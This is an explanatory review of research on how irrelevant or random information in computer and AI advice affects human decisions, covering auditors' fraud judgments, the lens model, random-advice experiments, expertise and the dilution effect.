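# How irrelevant information in computer-generated advice affects human decisions

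## What counts as irrelevant information and how its effect is measured

A decision support system is a computer system that gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors use these systems to help diagnose patients, auditors to assess the risk of fraud, and managers to forecast sales. Some of the information they display is irrelevant to the decision, as Durbin (1991) noted about the systems of the time in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*. Researchers have run experiments on irrelevant information since the 1970s. It can influence the user directly, weaken the effect of relevant evidence shown with it, distort the system's own analysis, or degrade the feedback the user learns from.

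Auditors routinely judge how likely it is that someone has falsified a client's accounts, and audit firms usually give them a checklist for this. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, prints one with nineteen yes-or-no risk factors, including heavy debt, high turnover of senior managers and control by a small group. Wood gave 140 senior auditors a file on Wordsworth Press, a hypothetical textbook publisher, and about half of them also had to fill in the checklist. Some versions of the file contained facts irrelevant to the risk of fraud. The client had dropped one of its 11 holidays, its property taxes had fallen because the local rates changed, and last year's audit had finished slightly under budget.

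A decision aid is any tool that structures a judgment, including a paper checklist. A computer program can also give an auditor a recommendation (treat this client as high risk), the evidence behind it, an explanation of how the recommendation follows from that evidence, an alert that interrupts the work, and feedback afterwards on how good the judgment was. Any of these outputs can contain irrelevant information, and aids differ a good deal in which ones they offer. Eining and colleagues (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared auditors who had a checklist, only the suggested assessment of a statistical model, an expert system (a program that draws conclusions from rules or profiles written down from human experts), or no aid.

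### A likelihood ratio of 1

Information is irrelevant, or non-diagnostic, when it is equally likely whichever answer is true. Diagnostic information is more likely under one answer than under another. Philosophers, psychologists and medical researchers often measure the difference, as Crupi and colleagues (2009) note, with Bayes's theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

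The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 10% of clients like Wordsworth have fraudulent accounts, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 9. The auditor then learns that the chief executive's family holds the management seats on the board. If this is nine times as likely in a fraudulent company as in an honest one, the odds rise to 1/9 × 9 = 1, a probability of 50%. If fraudulent and honest companies cancel holidays equally often, the ratio for the cancelled holiday is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Twenty more facts of the same kind should not change it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the equivalent definition that evidence is irrelevant to a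 hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is equally probable with or without it.

The ratio depends on the question as well as the fact. A cut in property taxes has no bearing on fraud, but it matters a great deal to an auditor checking the tax expense. Auditors commonly use one source for several tasks at once, as Wood points out, so there are good reasons why they receive facts that are irrelevant to a given task.

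The definition also covers output that looks like advice. For a test or an alarm, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. An alert that goes off for 30% of fraudulent companies and 30% of honest ones therefore has a ratio of 1, however urgent its wording. A recommendation chosen at random also has a ratio of 1.

### Wrong, redundant and excessive information

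Wrong information, unlike irrelevant information, can mislead someone who reasons flawlessly. An auditor will be misled, for example, by trusting a system that reports six outside directors when the board is full of the chief executive's relatives. Irrelevant information may be entirely true, and it only takes up time unless the user or the system mishandles it. Advice that is often wrong is not always irrelevant. A yes-or-no recommendation that does no better than chance is irrelevant, but one that does reliably worse than chance is diagnostic, and a user who knew its record should lean toward the opposite answer.

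Redundant information has a likelihood ratio of 1 only for someone who already knows what it conveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence as always relative to a person's existing beliefs, so the same item can be informative to one user but not to another. Suppose a second screen repeats the fact about the family on the board under the label "governance concern". The entry would have a ratio of 9 on its own, but it has a ratio of 1 for an auditor who has read the first screen. An auditor who counts it twice multiplies the prior odds of 1/9 by 9 twice, gets odds of 9 to 1, and arrives at 90% when the evidence supports 50%.

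Some researchers use "redundancy" more loosely, to mean correlation between cues, the items of information that a person can use in a judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, class redundancy as high when the average correlation between cues reaches 0.4. Redundancy of this kind does not make a cue uninformative, because cues that correlate at 0.4 can each still add information.

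Information can also be excessive, when every item is diagnostic but there are more items than the user can weigh. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's use of cues fitted the task less well when there were more than three cues (a matching index of 0.71) than when there were two or three (0.88). The tasks differed in other ways too, so the number of cues may not fully explain the difference. But Durbin describes a 1973 experiment in which Streufert attributed a loss of performance to irrelevance, where earlier work had attributed it to load. Adding six irrelevant facts to a file also makes the file longer, so a comparison with the short file cannot separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of length.

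### Who decides that a fact is irrelevant

An experimenter can set the likelihood ratio at exactly 1 in an artificial task, but with real professional material someone has to judge it. Wood had four audit partners and five managers rate 16 items from −5 (lowers the risk of fraud) to +5 (raises it), and kept as irrelevant the six whose average rounded to zero. This rule excluded generous fringe benefits, which averaged 0.6, and a job rotation scheme for junior managers, which might seem irrelevant but averaged −2.0. An average near zero can also hide disagreement. All nine raters gave zero to an audit that finished under budget, but the hiring of a consulting firm averaged −0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so some raters thought it mattered.

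Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) found even wider disagreement in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, when they asked seven experienced Norwegian managers to classify 41 fraud-related factors. The managers unanimously classified only five as diagnostic. Of the 174 auditors and accounting students who then completed the experiment, 58 classified at least one of its three diagnostic cues as no sign of fraud. Eilifsen and colleagues concluded that audit evidence lies on a continuum from clear warning signs to clearly irrelevant facts, and that competent people differ over the evidence in between.

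Experts could agree that an item is relevant and still be wrong, because a likelihood ratio depends on how often the item occurs with and without fraud. Eilifsen and colleagues cite work by Bell and Carcello (2000) in which some official warning signs, including high management turnover and pay tied to recorded performance, predicted fraud poorly. Turnover is on Wood's checklist, and Wood's raters gave pay tied to aggressive sales goals, which is similar to the pay sign, an average of +3.4. A checklist can therefore include items that the whole profession believes in but that have little diagnostic value, and a study that relies on expert ratings will count them as relevant.

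### The lens model

The likelihood ratio shows how much a single fact should change a single judgment. To study how irrelevant facts affect a person's accuracy over many cases, researchers often use the lens model, a statistical description that compares how cues predict the truth with how a person uses them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it in work on perception. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a 1955 study in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. A clinician's achievement is the correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47.

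Achievement by itself does not reveal where the errors come from. The lens model equation splits it up. The researcher fits two linear models to the same cues, one that predicts the truth and one that predicts the person's judgments, and then

achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann explain the terms with an example of physicians who use biopsy slides to estimate how long cancer patients will live.

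- Re is the predictability of the task: how closely the best linear combination of the slide's features tracks actual survival. No physician can change it.
- Rs is consistency: how closely a linear combination of the same features reproduces the physician's own estimates. It drops when similar slides get different answers.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is 1 when the physician gives the features the same relative weights as the truth does.
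- C is the correlation between what the two models leave over. It rises above zero when the physician makes good use of something that the linear models miss, such as a feature that the researcher failed to record.

In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, achievement averaged 0.55. The averages for its components were 0.81 for matching (G), 0.79 for predictability (Re), 0.80 for consistency (Rs) and only 0.05 for C. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks. Because C is usually small, the second half of the equation is often negligible, and achievement is roughly the product of matching, predictability and consistency.

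In lens-model terms an irrelevant cue is one that has little or no correlation with the truth, which is how Durbin defines it. Take two cues that are independent of each other and standardized, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The truth depends on cue 1 only, and C is 0. Let Re be 0.8 and Rs 0.9. A judge who ignores cue 2 has G = 1 and an achievement of 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Another judge gives cue 1 a weight of 1 and the irrelevant cue 2 a weight of 0.5. The model of the truth is then proportional to cue 1, and the model of the judge is cue 1 plus half of cue 2, which has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25. The correlation between them is

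G = 1/√1.25 = 0.894

and achievement falls to 0.894 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. With equal weights on the two cues it would fall to 0.51. These figures hold Rs at 0.9. If instead the judge's random scatter kept its absolute size, Rs would rise to about 0.92, since the judge now also follows cue 2 systematically, and the achievement of 0.64 would be 0.66.

Irrelevant information can also lower achievement by making a judge inconsistent. If cue 2 raises the judge's estimates in some cases and lowers them in others, with no pattern, it gets no weight on average. G then stays at 1, but Rs falls. A fall in Rs from 0.9 to 0.805 lowers achievement as much as the steady misweighting did. To improve, a judge who steadily misweights cue 2 needs to learn that it is worthless, while an inconsistent judge may already know this and need help applying a rule consistently.

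The equation can miss effects that matter for the audit experiments, because achievement is a correlation and ignores the average level and spread of the judgments. If irrelevant facts lowered every risk assessment by one point, or moved every assessment halfway toward the middle of the scale, achievement would not change. The dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant information to diagnostic information weakens a judgment, can take this form, so a researcher has to compare the judgments themselves to detect it.

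### Influence, impairment and lost learning

Studies of irrelevant information measure three easily confused outcomes: whether the user's answer changes (influence), whether it gets worse (impairment), and whether the user learns less. Each outcome needs its own comparison, because an answer can change without getting worse, and a user can learn less even if their answers during practice stay the same.

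Influence is the easiest to establish. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, show both the same relevant evidence, and add the irrelevant material for one group. Wood did this with a "relevant" and a "mixed" version of the Wordsworth file. To test whether the checklist changed the effect, Wood also used both versions without it, which made four groups for each level of fraud risk. Eilifsen and colleagues instead had the same people judge the relevant evidence, then read the additional facts and judge again. That design needs fewer participants, but asking for a second judgment may itself suggest that the new facts should matter. A group that judged twice without seeing new facts would show how much of the revision comes from repetition.

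Showing that irrelevant information impaired a judgment requires a correct answer to compare it with. *Review of expert systems in auditing* notes that auditors who reach different opinions on identical evidence are inconsistent, but nobody can tell which of them is wrong without knowing whether the accounts contained a material misstatement. Wordsworth Press is fictional, so there is no correct assessment of it to use for comparison. A lower assessment in the mixed group is evidence that the irrelevant facts had an influence, but it counts as impairment only if we assume that the assessments made without them were about right.

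Irrelevant information can also move a judgment closer to the right answer. Eilifsen and colleagues used a Bayesian benchmark of about 8% for the probability of fraud. Before seeing any non-diagnostic facts, participants who answered in probabilities missed it by 54 percentage points on average. With a benchmark so close to zero, nearly all of that error must be overestimation. Favourable non-diagnostic facts then lowered the estimates, on average moving them toward the benchmark. The benchmark comes from an earlier study whose case had no details about the client, so the right answer here was probably somewhat higher, but the non-diagnostic facts may still have made the estimates more accurate.

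When the correct answer is known, researchers can measure both the accuracy of people's judgments and the influence of irrelevant information on them. Durbin describes an experiment by Gaeth and Shanteau in which trained agricultural students judged soil texture, for which moisture is irrelevant. Gaeth and Shanteau recorded how accurate the judgments were and, separately, how much moisture influenced them.

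Whether researchers find impairment also depends on what they compare the aided user with. People using a system cluttered with irrelevant output may be less accurate than they would be with a clean version, but more accurate than they would be alone. The clean version is the right comparison for a designer deciding what to remove from the screen. An organisation deciding whether to use the system at all needs an unaided group, like the one Eining and colleagues included. It also needs the accuracy of the system alone, since a person and a system together can perform worse than the system would by itself.

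Learning can only be measured over time, preferably on new cases that users judge without the aid. While the aid is available, users may give correct answers without learning anything, or make mistakes that they later learn from. The effect of irrelevant material on learning is measured by comparing people who practised with it to people who practised without it. Both groups must start at the same level of performance, because Karelaia and Hogarth found that people who start out worst improve most. Improvement alone is weak evidence that any particular feedback taught anything, because in the same data the product of matching and consistency rose by an average of 0.28 between the first and last blocks of trials even when people received no feedback.

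*Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* compared four kinds of feedback by randomly assigning them to 96 people who were sorting drawn figures into categories. One group was told only "right" or "wrong", a second saw the correct category, a third saw the values of the cues, and a fourth saw the rule linking cues to categories. The group that saw the rule learned more about the task than the group told only "right" or "wrong". This was an early result in favour of cognitive feedback, which shows people how the cues relate to the truth or how they have been weighting them. Dorr, Eining and Groff, in *Using an Expert Systems Based Decision Aid in Accounting Information Systems*, likewise found that students learned more about internal controls from an expert system than from a checklist. Their comparison ranks the two aids but can't show whether the checklist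 held its users back, because no students practised without an aid.

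## Whether inexperienced users follow computer output that carries no information

A suggestion chosen at random has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's answer. In *The Impact of Computer Generated Information on the Choice Activity of Decision-Makers*, Luthans and Koester (1976) tested whether such suggestions change answers anyway, and whether it matters that a computer printed them. They expected people with no computer experience to be in awe of computers and trust them too much, and people with experience to be warier because they had often run into the machines' limits. Suggestions on computer print-out swayed the inexperienced students more than the experienced ones, but the same suggestions on ordinary paper swayed the experienced students more. The experiment therefore does not show that inexperienced people are easier to sway in general.

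### A test without right answers

The participants were 270 business students at the University of Nebraska, who thought they were helping to develop a profile of successful students. They had ten minutes to take a 20-question multiple-choice test that resembled a business school admission test. No question had a single right answer. All five options were wrong in fifteen questions and right in the other five. One question asked which of the words "accessible", "hierarchy", "feasible", "vacuum" and "phenomenal" was misspelled, though all five were spelled correctly.

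The experimenter then admitted that the test was hard and gave everyone five minutes to review their answers. The 104 students in the control groups did this on their own. The other 166 compared their answers with a list of suggested answers, which Luthans and Koester had picked at random. Some of them got the list on computer print-out paper, and others got it mimeographed (duplicated from a stencil) on plain white paper, with the same wording and layout. The experimenter said that the suggestions came from various sources and might or might not be correct, and the top of each list repeated the warning.

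Luthans and Koester classed 200 of the students as experienced. These students were finishing a second-year management course in which they had studied computerized information systems and played a management game on a computer. The 70 inexperienced students were finishing a first-year accounting course. They had never written a program or played such a game, and they did not regularly receive information from a computer. The table gives the average number of answers each group changed during the review, with the increase over the control group in brackets.

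| Students | No list | List on paper | List on print-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.62 | 4.10 (+1.48) | 6.28 (+3.66) |
| Experienced | 2.66 | 5.82 (+3.16) | 4.45 (+1.79) |

Students changed more answers with either list than without one. The print-out had about two and a half times the effect of the paper list on inexperienced students, but only a little over half its effect on experienced ones. Averaged over the two kinds of list, the number of changed answers rose by 2.6 for inexperienced students and 2.5 for experienced ones. Experienced students seem to have only partly distrusted the print-out, since those who got one still changed 1.8 more answers than those who got no list.

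Luthans and Koester tested each experience group separately and found that the three averages differed significantly in both (F = 16.1 for the experienced students and 7.5 for the inexperienced, p < .01 for each). Their main claim, however, is that the difference between print-out and paper was reversed between the two groups, and neither test covers that. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to check it. Print-out led to 2.18 more changes than paper among inexperienced students and 1.37 fewer among experienced ones. These two effects differ by 3.55 changes, with a standard error of about 1.03, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

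There are two reasons to be cautious about this calculation. The figures for the inexperienced students are not quite consistent, because their averages and standard deviations give an F of about 14, not 7.5. Even with the larger spread that an F of 7.5 would require, the gap is still about three standard errors. The calculation also assumes that students received their lists individually. The evidence is weaker if the experimenter gave a whole class the same kind of list, which the description does not rule out.

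### Changed answers and followed suggestions

Luthans and Koester reported how many answers students changed but not what they changed them to, so students who changed an answer may not have adopted the suggestion. A student who moved from B to D after the list suggested E counts the same as one who moved to E. A random suggestion matches a student's first answer about one time in five, so about 16 of the 20 suggestions would contradict it. If all 6.28 changes in the inexperienced print-out group were moves to the suggested answer, those students followed 39% of the suggestions that contradicted them. If only the 3.66 changes beyond the control group's number were such moves, they followed 23%.

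Part of that rise may also come from the instructions. Students with a list had to check their answers against it one by one, while the control students reviewed their answers however they liked. The instructions can't explain the difference between print-out and paper, because they were the same for both.

Every student had five right answers before the review and five after it, whatever they changed, so the experiment could show whether the suggestions influenced students but not whether following them could lower a score. It isn't clear that the students reasoned badly, because they had little confidence in their own answers and nobody told them that the suggestions were random. A list compiled from "various sources" would normally be somewhat better than guessing. The effect of the medium is harder to defend, since students should give identical suggestions the same weight. However, a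 student might have taken the print-out as a clue to who had compiled the list.

Another weakness of the comparison between experienced and inexperienced students is that Luthans and Koester could not assign experience at random, and the two groups also differed in year and course. Without a list, the groups changed almost exactly the same number of answers, so they were about equally inclined to second-guess themselves, but they might still have reacted differently to advice for reasons unrelated to computers. A general difference, such as being a year more mature, would not easily make students trust paper more and print-out less. But if the teachers of the management course had dwelt on the limits of computerized systems, their teaching alone could have caused the distrust, without hands-on experience.

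Students taking an aptitude test are also very different from managers who read computer reports every week. Koester and Luthans studied the question among working users of management information systems in *The Impact of the Computer on the Choice Activity of Decision Makers* (1979). They were concerned that, if the classroom result held at work, experienced users might be too sceptical of sound computer output, while inexperienced users might rely on computer output too much.

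Some independent evidence supports the idea that people hold computer advice in awe. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga gave 84 people advice and the reasoning behind it. Participants thought expert systems were more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same reasoning. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. But someone can hold these opinions about advisers without following their advice.

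### Random advice when accuracy can fall

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used random advice in a task that had right answers. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave a second opinion. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it contradicted the participant in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

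Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were also 72.1% accurate in those trials, the figures imply that they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer, so they still drew on what they had seen. But because most of their first answers were correct, they changed nearly twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

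The robot's random agreement also affected participants. They kept 98.8% of the answers it agreed with, and their confidence in those answers rose by an average of 16%. Such agreement hardly changes accuracy, but it makes users more confident for no reason. Participants never learned during the task whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its opinions were random.

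The robot's physical presence in the room made no difference to how often people followed it. Participants who rated it as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which fits the explanation that people followed it out of awe. But they rated it after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had just followed it.

### Experience with computers and AI

No recent experiment seems to have repeated the 1976 comparison of how people who do and do not know computers respond to random advice. The closest evidence is from research on advice that is usually right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who used grades and background data to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw an AI suggestion, and answered again. The suggestions were right in 11 of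 15 cases.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong and the participant's first answer was right, people with experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, and people without it 40.2% of the time. When the participant was wrong and the AI was right, the experienced group also switched less often, 47.1% of the time compared with 51.0%. So their caution was partly better judgment of the advice and partly a general reluctance to change their minds. In the statistical model, neither experience of AI nor self-rated knowledge of the subject had a significant effect of its own on switching.

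The format of the advice mattered more. Adding a written explanation multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 for people without AI experience, but only by about 1.8 for people with it. With a written explanation, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced participants 73.3% of the time and experienced ones 36.9% of the time. Bar charts showing the same kind of information misled experienced participants 59.0% of the time, more often than any other format did. As in the 1976 result, experienced people resisted one way of presenting the advice and not another. However, only the difference for written explanations was statistically significant, and Spillner and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing unexpected results, so the finding needs to be tested in a new study.

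People who are familiar with AI can still be influenced by irrelevant features of how it presents advice. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, studied 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. In each of six population comparisons, the AI recommended whichever answer the participant had not chosen. A participant who knew this rule would learn nothing from the recommendation, because their own answer determined it. Half of the design resembles the choice between print-out and paper. One group received the recommendation in neutral wording, and the other received it with remarks that acknowledged their perspective and called their first answer understandable.

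The friendly version raised the odds that participants would switch from a right answer to a wrong one by about 51%, and from a wrong answer to a right one by 80%. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Participants who knew more about AI reported checking more and suspending critical judgment less, but this is a correlation, and careful people may learn more about AI.

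To test whether experience itself changes how people use advice, an experimenter has to control who gets that experience. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) did this with novices learning to diagnose cancer, some of whom practised with an AI. In the later task, those who had practised with it were better at telling its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. This result depends on the probability of malignancy the researchers required to count the AI's output as a cancer diagnosis. With a cutoff of 0.95, people who had trained with the AI went against its wrong diagnoses significantly more often than people who had not, but with another cutoff the two groups did not differ.

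Novices who had trained with the AI were also better at judging their own accuracy when they later worked without it. It is therefore hard to tell whether they rejected the AI's errors because they had learned its weaknesses through practice or because they had become better at diagnosis.

### Expertise in the subject

Experience with computers is different from expertise in a subject. A radiologist with thirty years of practice, for example, may never have used an AI system. Luthans and Koester's experiment can't show how subject expertise affects people's responses to computer output, because nobody can be an expert on questions that have no answers.

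In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier research as showing that novices tend to follow even poor advice, while experts tend to discount even good advice. In the work they review, experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more likely to be misled by incorrect advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think the main cause is how competent people feel, which can differ from how competent they are.

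Studies of realistic tasks mostly suggest that novices examine AI output less critically than experts do. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), test takers could ask an AI assistant questions. Subject experts used it mainly to check answers they already had, and were more likely to notice and ignore its fabrications. Novices often pasted in the exam question almost word for word. In a study of 20 professionals, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), experts more often broke the task into parts and reviewed the output critically, while novices more often copied it after a superficial look. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), experts in a question-answering competition erred toward distrust. They missed useful AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by it in 1.7%.

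Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, found still less willingness to switch among 12 radiographers qualified to write diagnostic reports. They said they would change their minds in response to the AI's feedback in only 0.7% of cases. They had little reason to, since the AI's diagnosis matched their majority view in 26 of 30 examinations. The study included no novices, so it can't show whether expertise was the cause.

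These findings concern wrong advice, which can look odd to an expert, as a fabricated drug interaction does to a pharmacist. A random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time and may not look odd, so experts can resist it only by already knowing the answer and sticking to it. Experts plausibly do this more than novices, because they readily discount advice, but the studies above do not test this.

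Self-rated experts can also respond to features of a system that don't affect the quality of its advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment, people made personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. One group got advice on every decision. The other group got advice on only some decisions and knew that the system was selective. The researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice, so the gaps revealed nothing about the remaining advice. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when the system was selective, while people who did not tended to accept less.

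Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Confident users tire of reconciling advice with their own judgment, and they get a rest when the system occasionally gives none. Among these users, acceptance of the system that always gave advice declined over the series, even though its advice was never wrong. If the advice were worthless, the same fatigue would help users by making them less likely to accept it.

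How much a user loses by following random advice depends on what they know as well as on how often they follow it. Suppose a user answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, and reverses a fraction *r* of the answers that random advice contradicts, right and wrong alike. Accuracy in those cases then goes from *a* to *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*, which is a loss of

(2*a* − 1) × *r*

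A novice who is right 60% of the time and gives way 60% of the time loses 12 percentage points. An expert who is right 90% of the time and gives way only 30% of the time loses 24, because almost every reversal replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Someone who is guessing loses nothing. Novices can therefore be more easily influenced than experts but less harmed. Users can reduce the loss by giving way mainly when they are unsure. Participants in the drone experiment lost 18 points, compared with the roughly 26 the formula predicts, because they gave up their wrong answers more readily than their right ones.

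## How irrelevant details weaken relevant evidence, with and without a decision aid

When a screen or a file mixes irrelevant facts with relevant ones, people may give the relevant ones less weight. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described it in 1981, and Zukier continued the work in 1982. In one task, people predicted a student's grade point average (on a scale up to 4) from the number of hours the student studied each week. Tetlock and Boettger recount in *Accountability* (1989) that people drew strong conclusions from 3 hours or 31 hours alone. When they also read something useless, such as how many plants the student kept, they moved their predictions toward the middle, sometimes dramatically.

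*A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) describes other tasks from the 1981 experiments. Participants estimated how much electric shock a person would tolerate, how many films someone had seen, and whether someone was likely to be a child abuser. In the child abuser task, predictions became more moderate as participants read more irrelevant facts.

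The result depends on the facts being irrelevant. If people think a student who plays tennis three times a month is probably average, a more average prediction is sensible. Tetlock and Boettger checked for this in their version of the GPA task. They kept a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of 45 students had rated it useless for the prediction. They then asked 15 other people whether the chosen facts meant anything in combination, and 40 more whether any of the facts pointed to an average GPA. Most of these raters considered the facts uninformative.

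### Matching, averaging and assuming relevance

Nisbett and colleagues thought that people judge a case by how well it matches a typical example. To predict whether a student will get poor grades, people compare the student with their picture of a typical student with poor grades. Features that the two share improve the match, and features that only one of them has worsen it. A student who studies three hours a week matches well, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants matches less well, because the picture includes neither.

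If people judge by matching, the typicality of the irrelevant detail should matter. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that extra information could weaken, strengthen or leave unchanged the link that people saw between a social category and a behaviour, depending on how typical the information was.

Another explanation, which Shanteau explored in the 1970s, is that people average the evidence when they should be adding it up. Each cue has a value *s* on the scale of the judgment and a weight *w*, and

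judgment = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose an auditor rates the risk of fraud from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. A suspicious transaction has a value of 8 and a weight of 1, so on its own it leads to a rating of 8. The auditor then reads a neutral fact with a value of 5 and gives it a weight of 0.5. The rating falls to

(1 × 8 + 0.5 × 5) / (1 + 0.5) = 10.5 / 1.5 = 7

A second neutral fact lowers the rating to 6.5, and six in total lower it to 5.75. The rating stays at 8 only if the auditor gives the neutral facts no weight. Bayesian reasoning instead adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, and an irrelevant fact adds log 1, which is zero.

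Averaging also predicts that weak evidence will dilute strong evidence. If the auditor finds a second, milder sign of fraud with a value of 6 and a weight of 1, the average falls from 8 to 7, although the case for fraud has become stronger. *How Do We Prefer Our Candidates?* (Eden, 2012) describes a similar pattern, in which people think less of a list of high-quality items once it also includes mediocre ones. Matching does not predict this for the auditor, because a mild sign of fraud is still a feature that the client shares with a typical fraudulent company. If people average, removing irrelevant facts from a display will not fully prevent dilution, because weak but relevant facts will also dilute the strong ones.

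According to the conversational explanation, people assume that whatever they are told is relevant. In ordinary conversation nobody mentions a student's plants without a reason, so participants may infer that the experimenter considers the plants informative. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this assumption, based on an experiment in which irrelevant information weakened the influence of good or bad information about a product. Users of a decision support system would naturally assume the same, since somebody chose each item on the screen. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that this assumption explains much about auditors, who collect facts from many sources and have to sort them every day. Tetlock and Boettger also told their participants that the information might or might not be useful, but those who expected to justify their predictions still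 showed the dilution effect.

Psychologists have not settled which explanation is right. Igou and Kemmelmeier argued over the evidence for the conversational explanation in a series of articles in 2007, and a year later Bonner described the theories as "still under construction".

All three explanations assume that the irrelevant facts make the judgment worse. But people may instead overreact to a single piece of strong evidence, and the irrelevant facts may correct this. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people to judge the likelihood ratios, so each judgment could be checked separately. As their title indicates, they attribute the effect to people's inferences, not to dilution.

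### Whether the effect replicates

Early experiments on dilution were small. Tetlock and Boettger, for instance, had ten people in each condition. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, repeated the GPA task with 796 people. They preregistered the experiment, committing to a plan before collecting the data. Participants saw evidence of a high or a low GPA, either alone or with irrelevant facts, such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. The researchers varied these facts so that the result would not depend on a few of them. They found no evidence of dilution and concluded that the effect is less robust than earlier researchers had claimed.

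Judgments of moral character gave the opposite result. In *The Moral Dilution Effect*, McHugh and Igou (2025) ran four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged people who had behaved well or badly. Irrelevant information made the judgments less extreme in both directions, though the effect was more robust for people who had behaved badly. McHugh and Igou ruled out the explanation that everyday details soften a judgment by making a wrongdoer seem more human.

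Seth (2022), in *When judging candidate's, less is more*, proposed that dilution appears in some tasks and not others because people may be able to disregard obviously irrelevant facts but not irrelevant facts that seem useful. This could reconcile the two large sets of results, because almost any fact about a person can seem to bear on their character, while cheerfulness has little to do with grades. It is still a hypothesis, and the studies differ in many other ways. But the failed replication used the task that made the effect well known, so we can't assume without testing that irrelevant facts will dilute a given professional judgment.

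### Dilution among auditors

Auditors are trained to evaluate evidence, and dilution could have serious consequences in their work. An auditor who finds signs of fraud and then reads a dozen harmless facts might decide that the client is less risky. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, was the first to test auditors for this effect. As Perry describes the experiment, auditors read about a client, then about events that raised or lowered the risk of fraud, along with a year of irrelevant working papers. They estimated a smaller change in risk than they did in a separate task, where they rated the same kinds of events without the working papers. When the events raised the risk, irrelevant facts that put the client in a good or bad light had a stronger effect than neutral ones. When the events lowered it, the tone of the facts made no difference.

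Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, gave each auditor six cases. They told some auditors that their answers would remain anonymous and others that they might have to defend their answers to a panel of experienced auditors. Both groups rated the risk of fraud lower when a case included irrelevant facts. Auditors who might have to defend their ratings gave higher ones overall, but irrelevant facts did not lower their ratings any more than the other group's. This conflicts with Tetlock and Boettger's finding that irrelevant information diluted students' predictions more when the students had to justify them. They concluded that accountability makes people use more of the information without making them better at telling which of it is useful.

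Later work with auditors did not resolve the conflict. Glover found in 1997 that accountability had no effect on dilution, but Wood reports that Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), found that it affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was. Glover also found that time pressure reduced dilution, presumably because auditors concentrated on the most important facts, but did not eliminate it.

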